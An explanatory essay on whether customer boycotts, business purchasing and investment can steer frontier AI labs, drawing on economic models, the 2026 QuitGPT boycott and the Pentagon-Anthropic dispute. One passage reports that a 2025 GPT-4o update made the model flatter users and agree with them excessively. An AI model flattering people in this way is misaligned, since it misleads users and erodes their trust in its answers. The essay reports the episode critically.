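# Can markets steer AI development? Customers, investors and price signals

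## How buying and investing could steer an industry

Companies decide which AI systems to build, but people outside those companies can influence the decisions with money. Customers buy a product or refuse it. Investors supply or withhold capital, and shareholders vote on some of a company's affairs. The resulting prices, from subscription fees to share prices, give managers a reason to do more of one thing and less of another. Nobody coordinates these purchases, but together they determine much of what an industry makes. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow listed the market as one of the ways a society makes collective choices, along with voting, dictatorship and convention, meaning a traditional set of rules such as a religious code. Whether buying and investing can direct the development of advanced AI depends on how this kind of influence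 works and which company decisions people hope to change.

The companies that matter most here are frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Their money comes from customers, investors and business partners, and one firm is often more than one of these. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and more than 11,900 of its customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. It raised about $91.6 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models, as does Amazon (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in a round that closed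 in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so outsiders can invest in the lab only by buying shares in the whole group.

### Prices, purchases and complaints

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), is the classic account of how prices coordinate strangers. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is never all in one place. A shipper knows which boats are sailing half empty, an estate agent knows of an opening that will be gone next week, and no planning board could collect such facts in time. Prices make collecting them unnecessary. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes more expensive. Its users and the users of its substitutes then economise, although hardly any of them know what happened. A shopper who buys tomatoes in a glass jar because the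 tinned ones have become more expensive helps to save tin without thinking about it.

In Hayek's example of a tin shortage, people can respond to the shortage without knowing its cause, which he thought was very significant. This is purely an advantage for saving tin, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change how a company behaves, because a cancelled subscription lowers revenue by the same amount whether the customer disliked the price or the company's safety record. Hayek was also writing against people who clamoured for "conscious direction" of the economy, and he was impressed that prices lead people to do useful things that none of them intended. His argument gives people who hope to steer AI with their spending grounds to think that money can coordinate millions of strangers, but much less reason to expect the particular result they want.

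Consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers' spending decides what an economy produces. If enough people in a town stop buying white bread and ask for rye, the baker bakes rye, even if he prefers white. The phrase comes from the economist William Hutt, and Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* traces his thinking through the 1920s and 1930s. In a 1936 book, Hutt called consumers sovereign when they have kept the power that comes from demanding goods or declining to, rather than handing it over to political institutions. Frank Fetter had already compared buying to voting in 1905, when he wrote that "The market is a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". Ludwig von Mises added that consumers can revoke a producer's mandate at any moment.

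Hutt meant consumer sovereignty as an ideal against which to judge real economies. He thought it required competition, which a strong state had to enforce, and he doubted the social value of advertising that sets out to persuade. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, points out that Hutt gave only passing attention to efficiency and cared mainly about who holds power in a free society. That makes his idea a natural starting point for asking who directs AI, though spending gives the rich more influence than the poor. Desmarais-Tremblay notes that Hutt's socialist opponents Beatrice and Sidney Webb also accepted that consumers' wants should be the main factor in deciding what gets made. They disagreed with him over how it gets made, since a factory can satisfy its customers and still exploit its workers.

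In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation that disappoints: exit, which means leaving it, and voice, which means staying and pressing it to change. Parents who are unhappy with a school can move their child elsewhere, or they can argue for changes at the next meeting. If they move the child, they don't have to persuade anyone and the school loses a pupil, but the head teacher may never learn why. Arguing explains the problem, but it takes more effort and achieves nothing if the people in charge ignore it. Customers can exit a company by cancelling a subscription, and investors can exit by selling their shares. Both can use voice by complaining, and investors can also vote at shareholders' meetings.

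### From a payment to a decision

Money influences a company's decisions by changing what its managers stand to gain from each option. Suppose a lab can release a model today or spend another month testing it, and the month would cost $100 million in lost sales. If customers are indifferent to testing, managers who look only at profit will release the model today. If customers worth $150 million would leave over a hasty release, waiting is more profitable. Customers who would leave in either case reduce the company's revenue but give it no reason to wait, because it loses their business whichever option it chooses.

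Investors influence a company through its cost of capital, which is the return it must offer to obtain their money. A data centre that yields 10 percent a year is worth building if the company can raise money at 8 percent, but not at 12. When some investors stay away, the company may have to offer the others a higher return, and projects that were barely worthwhile no longer are. New investment has the opposite effect and makes more projects worthwhile.

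Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) model this chain mathematically in *Exit versus Voice*, using pollution as the example. Each firm either stays dirty and does harm *h*, or pays a fixed cost *d* to become clean. Cleaning up is good for society exactly when *h* is greater than *d*. Some people care about others, and a weight λ between 0 and 1 measures how much. Someone with λ = 0.1 values a dollar of benefit to other people as much as ten cents for herself.

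In this model, exit means that customers boycott a dirty firm or investors sell its shares. Both lower the firm's market value, and some managers who want to maximise that value then switch to the clean technology. But a lower price also attracts buyers who do not care that the firm is dirty. Broccardo and her co-authors cite reports of hedge funds buying the oil shares that responsible investors had sold. If a tiny discount is enough to attract such buyers, the firm's market value barely falls and its managers have little reason to switch.

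Participation also depends on what others do, because people join only if their λ is above a cutoff that shifts with everyone else's choices. Unless the most responsible people would bear most of the clean-up cost themselves, the only stable outcome is that nobody boycotts and nobody sells. In the model, a boycott can even do damage by pushing firms to clean up when the cost exceeds the harm.

In theory, voice looks much stronger than exit. Suppose that cleaning up would cost a firm $10 million and prevent $15 million of harm, and that a shareholder owns a millionth of the firm. If a vote for the clean technology passes, it costs her $10. Society's net gain is $5 million, which she values at $5,000 even if her λ is only 0.001, so she votes for it. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that if a majority of investors are even slightly responsible, a vote brings about the best outcome for society.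 If the majority is purely selfish, the vote achieves nothing and exit works better, though it generally still falls short. The result assumes that shareholders get a binding vote on exactly this question, which means setting aside existing rules of corporate governance, and those rules matter a great deal at the frontier labs.

### Three kinds of decision

Choosing between clean and dirty technology is a single decision, but a frontier lab makes many, and a payment that changes one may not affect the others.

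Customers experience a product's features directly, including what the system can do, how it behaves, what it costs and whether it shows advertisements. A user who hates advertisements can therefore see them and leave. Two labs have taken different approaches to advertising. Rijo found no plan in Anthropic's share prospectus to sell it, whereas OpenAI said in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks.

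Safeguards and conditions of release cover how a lab tests a model, which requests the model refuses, who may use it and on what terms, and whether outsiders may inspect the work. Customers notice some of this, for instance when a model refuses a harmless request, but much of it happens before they see the product.

Ordinary purchases also affect capability research, meaning how fast a lab builds stronger models and which abilities it pursues, in ways the buyer may not want. OpenAI describes its business as a flywheel in which computing power yields more capable models, the models yield better products, and revenue from the products pays for further investment. If that is right, a customer who picks a lab for its careful safeguards is also paying for faster research.

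A company may be willing to add a safeguard on its own but unwilling to slow its research unless its rivals do too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes Anthropic in this way. He reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve AI systems, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow its research only if the whole industry slows. Delaying a release need not slow research either, because of internal use, meaning a lab's use of its own models in its own work. Researchers can work with a model while its public release is postponed for extra testing.

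### Four conditions for steering

Buying and investing always affect an industry, but they steer it only under certain conditions. Buyers and investors must be able to observe what they want to influence, and they must bear its consequences or care about them. They must also move enough money together, and the company's response must affect the decision they want to influence.

A programmer can find out within a day whether an AI model writes good code, but using it reveals little about how the lab tested for rare and dangerous behaviour or what it intends to build next. *Exit versus Voice* leaves out this problem by assuming that everyone knows the size of the harm. People who worry about advanced AI, however, disagree about how large the harm is, and they depend on what labs publish or outsiders uncover.

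Knowing about a harm doesn't change what customers or investors do unless some of them care about it. Broccardo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to get vaccinated early in an epidemic. The vaccination is worth 20 to her and a total of 100 to the people she would otherwise infect, and it costs her 30. If she thinks only of herself, she refuses. If she gives other people's benefit a weight of λ relative to her own, she accepts when 20 + 100λ is more than 30, which means λ must be above 0.1. A buyer of AI services is in the same position whenever the risk falls mostly on strangers, which economists call an externality.

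OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers in March 2026, so one cancellation is lost in normal daily variation. To have an effect, people need to act together, and each has to believe that the others will follow through. This is again easier in the model than in reality, because the model assumes that everyone can see who has left and that those who leave can commit to staying away. According to the paper, exit is even weaker without these assumptions. Large investors need fewer others to act with them. OpenAI raised over $3 billion from individual investors in its March round, the first it had opened to them through banks. In the same round, Amazon alone agreed to put in $50 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

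Even a large and determined group can get a response it did not ask for. In the model, the polluting firm can win people back only by cleaning up. A lab that is losing customers over safety could test its models more thoroughly, but it could also cut prices, advertise, or look for customers who worry less. Buyers and investors can limit these options by attaching conditions to their money. For example, $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI depends on the company either going public or reaching a technological milestone. A monthly subscriber cannot set such conditions and can only stay or leave, and perhaps explain why.

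## Consumers who switch, cancel or boycott

A single cancellation has no visible effect on a large AI company, so in early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT tried to get many people to quit OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, at the same time. It suggested alternatives including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

### The QuitGPT campaign

The campaign began in January 2026 with a complaint about political donations. Public records had shown that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. The activists soon added that the US immigration agency ICE was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. The organisers said that more than 17,000 people had signed a pledge on their website, according to an early TechRadar report, *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

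Little of this was about how OpenAI develops AI. The news site Attack of the Fanboy describes the organisers as a mix of climate campaigners and experienced grassroots activists who took their idea from a video by the marketing professor Scott Galloway. He had argued that a fall in OpenAI's subscriber numbers could affect the wider stock market and so put pressure on the president. Others joined because they disliked the product. According to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, many heavy users were tired of long-winded, preachy answers, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company "screwed up" the writing in recent updates. By then the organisers were claiming over 700,000 pledges to cancel a $20-a-month subscription.

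On 27 February Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract. The campaign then grew much faster. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reported a count of more than 1.5 million a few days later. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that the organisers were claiming more than 2.5 million about a week after the deal. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March.

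Nobody outside the campaign audited these counts, and they do not all measure the same thing. The 700,000 were people who had promised to cancel. The two later figures also include people who had only shared a boycott message on social media, so they may count people who never paid for ChatGPT. A later newsletter article, *Raving Against the Machine*, credits the campaign with more than four million cancelled subscriptions. That would be 8 percent of the 50 million subscribers OpenAI had in February, and the figure is probably a count of all supporters rather than cancellations.

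Phone data are a more independent source. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the day before. One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose 775 percent. Daily American users fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, though the weekend may explain part of the fall. Compared with the previous week, app users were down only 2 percent, while website visits were down 17 percent. Worldwide, the app's daily users rose 3 percent on the Monday.

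None of these figures shows how many paying customers OpenAI lost. Lee reports how much uninstalls grew but not how many there were, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and customers who cancel can keep using the free version.

Claude gained at the same time, rising from 124th place in Apple's US App Store on 28 January to first on 28 February. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Some of the newcomers paid, since Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28 percent on the Friday and another 25 percent on the Saturday. But a chart position reflects recent downloads, and by Lee's figures ChatGPT still had 60 times as many mobile users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that ChatGPT was still right behind Claude in the chart.

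Altman first defended the contract by pointing to its "technical safeguards", but in early March OpenAI said it would add wording to rule out the intentional surveillance of Americans. He later called the contract "opportunistic and sloppy", as Futurism reported. OpenAI kept working with the military, and in May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, to run AI on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The contract also had many critics outside the campaign, so the cancellations do not fully explain the new wording.

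### After the spike

Some of the effect lasted into the spring. Futurism, again citing Sensor Tower, reported that ChatGPT uninstalls were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 percent higher in April. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) used card payments by about 28 million American consumers to report that the number paying for Claude grew by roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, and that the growth continued after the March rush. QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, by then as a youth movement, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

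It is hard to say how much of Claude's growth came from the boycott, because ChatGPT was already losing ground. The blogger Alberto points out in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that ChatGPT's share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, before the campaign had attracted much notice. Gemini and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had gained most of the share that ChatGPT lost.

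OpenAI kept growing despite the boycott. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reported that people of all age groups sent more messages in the first quarter, although this average could easily hide a weak March. By December ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and paying users had grown from 50 million to over 100 million, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. These numbers might have been higher without the boycott, but nobody can observe that.

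A fast-growing market makes this kind of loss hard to see, because a company can lose many customers and still report a higher total every quarter. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. When one company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, and there was little sign that the leading products took users from each other.

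### What the departures cost

Alberto worked out what a much larger boycott would do to OpenAI's revenue. He imagined 10 million people leaving, four times QuitGPT's count at the time, and assumed that 5 percent of them paid. That makes 500,000 lost subscriptions at $20 a month, or $120 million a year. OpenAI was aiming for revenue of about $30 billion in 2026, so the loss comes to 0.4 percent. (Alberto's own figure of 0.33 percent is slightly too low.)

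OpenAI's annualised revenue had since grown to $50 billion by the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), and $120 million is 0.24 percent of that. The share of users who pay has also risen, to about one in twelve. If 10 million typical users left now, OpenAI would lose about 830,000 subscribers and $200 million a year, again 0.4 percent of its revenue.

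People who join a boycott may not be typical users. At the other extreme, suppose that all 2.5 million people in the campaign's March count had been paying $20 a month and cancelled. OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 2 percent of the $30 billion it was aiming for. That loss would be noticeable, but OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026.

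Free users matter even less to revenue. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts OpenAI's advertising revenue at about $3 billion a year, or less than $3 per free user. Answering free users' questions also uses computing power, so the company may save money in the short run when one leaves, though it loses a possible subscriber and a user it can mention to investors.

Protest cancellations are also hard to detect because so many people cancel anyway. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments by 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 percent of customers were still paying after a year. If 45 percent of OpenAI's 50 million subscribers stayed that long, 27.5 million would still leave within the year for ordinary reasons, or about 75,000 a day. The campaign's count of 2.5 million equals about 33 days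 of these ordinary cancellations. Managers who look only at the totals could miss a protest or attribute it to a rival's new model.

### When others buy more

Some people want less of a product to be made, whoever sells it. A campaign to slow down the AI industry, for instance, might ask people to use less AI altogether. Such a campaign would have the added problem that when some people buy less, the price tends to fall, which leads others to buy more.

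The size of this offset depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices. Economists measure these responses with elasticities. Let *s* be the percentage by which producers cut their output when the price falls by 1 percent, and *d* the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases. Then for every unit that someone forgoes, total output falls by

*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If some buyers in a market of 1,000 units forgo 100 units, or 10 percent, producers have more than they can sell and the price falls. When *s* is 0.5 and *d* is 1.5, each 1 percent drop in price reduces output by 0.5 percent and raises other people's purchases by 1.5 percent, closing 2 percentage points of the gap. The price therefore has to fall by 5 percent, at which point producers make 25 fewer units and other buyers take the remaining 75. The net cut is 0.25 units for each unit forgone, which matches the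 formula.

Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, call this effect dampening and show that it weakens consumers' motive to buy less. A consumer who gives full weight to the harm her purchases do to others will still buy too much if she realises that other buyers will undo part of her sacrifice. In a survey, the economists found that many people do not anticipate the effect. In a market for a single good, these naive consumers behave more responsibly than well-informed ones. With several goods, they can behave less responsibly, because they also overlook how their choices affect other markets.

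For AI, *d* depends on whether people leave one product or give up AI entirely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25 percent. About 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor, and 14.5 percent said they would stop using AI tools. Based on these answers, *d* is about 1.4 for ChatGPT alone and 0.6 for AI as a whole, leaving aside the 22 percent who would choose a cheaper plan. With *s* at 0.5, the net cut per unit would be about 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.46 for AI as a whole. These are rough figures from a small sample, and people do not always do what they say they will. They still suggest that more of the cut remains when people give up AI entirely than when they leave one product.

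QuitGPT mostly asked people to switch brands. When a subscriber moves from ChatGPT to Claude, she uses about as much AI as before, and her $20 a month goes to another frontier lab. Switching suits a campaign against one company's conduct, but it does nothing to slow the industry.

The formula describes a market in which the price adjusts freely and producers can vary their output. But computing capacity takes a long time to build, so in the short run *s* and the net cut are both close to zero. The data centres stay just as busy because other customers use the capacity that the departing ones free up.

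Revenue falls more than output. In the example with 1,000 units, output falls by 2.5 percent, but each unit also sells for 5 percent less, so revenue falls by about 7.4 percent. If capacity were fixed, output would not fall, but the price would have to drop by 6.7 percent for all the capacity to be sold, and revenue would drop by the same percentage. In the long run, a company with less revenue can afford fewer data centres, so a large enough boycott might still slow its growth.

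Even this effect disappears if the company has customers waiting. OpenAI limits how much its paying subscribers can use, and it annoyed many of them when it changed those limits, according to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*. When a company rations its product, another customer, perhaps a business that pays more, can use the capacity freed by someone who cancels. The lab can also use that capacity for its own research, in which case people who cancelled to slow down AI research would have freed some computing power for it.

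### Publicity

Companies sometimes give in to boycotts that have barely reduced their sales, so lost revenue cannot be the only thing that matters to them. A boycott could therefore work even though these numbers make it look nearly useless.

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, argued that successful boycotts are narrow and easy. Alberto quotes his examples, the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and of the beer Bud Light in 2023, which each had a clear target and plenty of good alternatives. The advice is sensible, and Egan and colleagues' evidence that people switch readily between AI services suggests that ChatGPT is easy to leave. But both examples are successes, and finding out why they succeeded also requires looking at boycotts that failed, some of which may have been just as narrow and easy.

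In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American corporations between 1990 and 2005 and compared the companies that conceded something with those that did not. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already been declining. King has since said that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying.

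His finding fits the events of March 2026. OpenAI changed the wording of its contract within days, long before the cancellations could have shown up in a quarterly result. If bad publicity prompted the change, the organisers' inflated counts may have helped them more than accurate ones would have, because they made better headlines. The dispute also made Claude known to many people who had never heard of it.

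Publicity also has limits. King took his cases from newspaper reports, so they leave out boycotts that got no coverage, which probably failed more often. Attention also fades quickly. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2023) studied the food company Goya, whose chief executive praised Trump in 2020. Opponents called for a boycott, while supporters urged people to buy Goya's products. Sales rose by 22 percent, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Investors don't seem to have minded the bad press about OpenAI much, since the company closed its $122 billion funding round at the end of that March.

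A campaign that relies on publicity also needs a demand that a company can meet without giving up much. OpenAI could add a clause to a contract, but it could not undo its president's donation. It also could not easily have satisfied a public that asked it to slow its research, because newspapers can check whether a contract has changed but can see little of a research programme.

### What customers do change

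Users have had more success with complaints about the product itself, and two episodes with GPT-4o show how fast a company can respond. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and long kept it as the default in ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them far too readily. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many users found it unusable and that OpenAI withdrew the update after a week.

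Users had also helped to cause the problem. OpenAI explained in May 2025 that it had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, and the company released it. People evidently enjoy flattery in a single answer but find it tiresome after a week, so a company that follows its customers' wishes has to decide which reaction to follow.

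In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 was better at programming and made fewer factual errors, but many users had grown attached to the older model's manner and protested. Altman quickly announced that GPT-4o would return, at first for paying users. In October he promised a new version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o, use many emojis or act like a friend if people wanted it to.

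In this case, customer pressure worked against a safeguard. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The people who wanted GPT-4o back were asking for a model that OpenAI considered worse in this respect. OpenAI brought it back, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

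Both protests concerned a change that users noticed within days and that OpenAI could reverse almost at once by switching back to an earlier model. The users also agreed on what they wanted, so the company could respond much more easily than it could to QuitGPT's mix of complaints about politics, immigration, the military and long-winded answers.

A product that customers dislike can reduce revenue far more than a boycott. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to a poor reception. At the end of that month, its annualised revenue was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20 percent below the company's hopes, which people inside OpenAI blamed largely on the new model. Huxiu reports that spending by both individuals and businesses grew less than planned. The shortfall is about $12 billion a year, a hundred times what Alberto's imaginary boycott would cost. GPT-6.2 cannot have caused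 all of it, because the model was on sale for only the last two weeks of the period, but the shortfall gives OpenAI a very strong reason to make its next model more pleasant to work with.

Egan and colleagues found the same sensitivity to quality in their card data, where customers switched providers more often around major model releases. People cared much more about having some AI service than about which company supplied it. A lab that falls behind can therefore lose customers quickly, which makes it commercially riskier to postpone a release for more testing.

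Customers seem to value some safeguards, at least those that protect them personally. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. She had them choose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price, whether the company's staff could read conversations, whether it trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. She estimated that people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, more than half the price of a typical subscription, and would pay more when the task was sensitive. In practice, though, the users who took steps to protect their privacy were mainly those who knew what a company did with their data, and worrying about it made little difference.

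Trust alone did not win many customers either. Among people who ranked both, 59 percent considered Claude more trustworthy than ChatGPT, but 58 percent of all users had ChatGPT as their main assistant and only 7 percent had Claude. Claude did far better in coding, where it handled a third of all tasks, perhaps because programmers can easily check the results.

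## Business and government customers

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The company had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and about $13.1 billion of that, or 80 percent, came from businesses that pay by usage (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Individual subscribers can account for at most the remaining $3.2 billion.

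OpenAI probably relies much more on individuals. If each of its 100 million paying users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, nearly half of its annualised revenue of $50 billion. This is a rough guess, since some subscribers have cheaper or more expensive plans and the count may include employees whose companies pay. The split between individuals and businesses is harder to define for Google, which sells Gemini and its office software to companies as a bundle with one price, according to The Information.

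Governments spend little by comparison, at least directly. In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. If spent evenly, that would be about 0.3 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Contractors who use Claude in their work for the government spend much more, which became important when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out.

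Anthropic's business revenue comes from many large accounts. If the 11,900 customers who each spend at least $100,000 a year had brought in all of the $13.1 billion, they would have spent an average of about $1.1 million each in those six months, or less than 0.01 percent of the company's revenue. A typical large customer therefore has almost as little influence alone as a household does. A handful of customers could still be spending hundreds of millions, and Anthropic would notice if one of them left.

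Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and many contracts let business customers cut their use or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years, and it owes much of that whether or not its customers stay. It is therefore offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A customer that accepts gives up the threat of leaving, which is most of its influence over the company.

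### Why a business pays for safety

A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot usually loses a few minutes. A company that puts the same chatbot on its website may have to honour a promise the chatbot should not have made, or explain to customers why their data leaked. It may also face bad publicity.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot answers a million questions a month, and one answer in 10,000 leads to a complaint that costs $500 to settle. The retailer then pays $50,000 a month to settle 100 complaints. A model that makes half as many of these mistakes is worth up to $25,000 more a month to the retailer. The retailer can check the difference before it buys by running both models on a large set of old questions.

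Rare failures are harder for customers to take into account when choosing a product. A failure that happens once in ten million answers and costs $500,000 is just as expensive on average, but the retailer would see it only about once every ten months. A test with 10,000 old questions would almost certainly miss it. Business customers therefore have good reason to demand fewer common errors, but they depend on the lab for information about rare ones.

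Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, presents safety on its cover as part of the company's legal purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' returns against a stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI. This explains to investors why the company might give up some profit for safety, but it is not evidence that safety attracts customers. If safety always paid for itself, the company would hardly need a legal purpose to protect it.

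Purchasing data also offer little evidence that business customers favor safer models. The payments company Ramp tracks what more than 30,000 businesses spend on its corporate cards. The share paying for AI fell from 42.5 to 42 percent in June 2025, the first drop since the start of 2023. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told The Information that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions and that some seemed to be switching to free tools or ones included with their office software. The drop was tiny, and the data are now old. The drop is consistent with customers looking for the lowest price, but it does not show how they choose between two paid models when one is safer.

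Anthropic's growth is also hard to interpret. The company is known for its interest in safety, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. But Claude is very good at programming, and revenue figures don't distinguish businesses that buy it for that reason from those that buy it because they trust the company.

### How much safety the market produces

Even if businesses pay for safety, they may get too much or too little of it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

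Events in the model happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. It negotiates a fee with each agency separately.
3. Each agency decides whether to pay for further safety training on its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until travellers buy it all.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model backwards, starting from the sales.

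An agency's cost of serving one traveller is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b*/*n*^β is a penalty for accidents. The penalty starts at *b* and shrinks as the amount of safety data, *n*, grows, and β determines how fast it shrinks. If *a* is $10, *b* is $4 and β is one half, the cost is $14 with one unit of data, $12 with four and $11 with sixteen. Each halving of the penalty takes four times as much data, so at some point more training costs more than it saves.

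The provider and the agency both contribute to *n*. The agency's data count in full, while the provider's more general data count for less because they are less relevant to travel. Each agency has a target for *n* and adds whatever the provider's training doesn't cover. If the target is 100 and the provider's training is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If the provider raises its contribution to 80, the agency adds only 20, and the chatbot is no safer. The provider's extra effort improves safety only once its total contribution exceeds the agencies' target and they stop adding anything.

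The agencies set this target higher than is best for them as a group. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more trips, but it takes some of those sales from its rivals, which adds nothing for the industry as a whole. Under Tsoy's formulas, a cost saving is worth twice as much to the agency as to the industry when four agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If β is again one half, the agencies aim for about 59 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

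This is too much only from the industry's point of view. Travellers gain when lower costs lead to lower prices. With their gain included, the best level of investment in the same example is about 8 percent above what the agencies choose. The agencies invest too much by this broader standard only when competition is fiercer. The standard still leaves out any direct harm that accidents do to travellers.

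The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety. In the main version of the model, it loses nothing from accidents and gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. But it has to pay for the training before it negotiates its fees. If it can secure only half of the agencies' gain, it pays for all of the training but gets only half of the benefit. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates its own fee, and nobody arranges a joint payment.

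The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider charges a fixed fee and secures half the gain, and the value of its data grows with the square root of the quantity. While the agencies still do some of the training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. This wastes money, because each agency pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them, but it does not reduce safety. When the provider does all the training, a shortfall makes the product less safe. But competition then tends to reduce the shortfall, since agencies that fear losing sales to rivals will pay more for a safer model.

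Tsoy finds that the provider invests more if it charges a fixed subscription than if it charges for each use, because the agencies use the model less when every use costs them money. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from charges for use, so by this reasoning it has the weaker incentive to invest. But the provider also invests more when it has many customers, because they all benefit from the same training, and Anthropic has thousands of customers.

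The model covers everyday errors, such as bad advice and offensive replies, but not catastrophic risk. Its agencies want safety because accidents cost them money, and its cost formula assumes that accidents become rarer at a predictable rate as the training data grow. The results therefore give no reason to expect business customers to pay a lab to prevent a disaster. The main model also has only one provider, so agencies cannot threaten to move to a rival lab, as real businesses can.

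Tsoy also assumes more safety training never makes the product less useful. The assumption is reasonable for a travel agency, which does not want its chatbot to give legal advice, but not for a customer who wants to do something the safeguards block.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, became that kind of customer. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main source here for the facts of the department's dispute with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote it after both sides had submitted their evidence.

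American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

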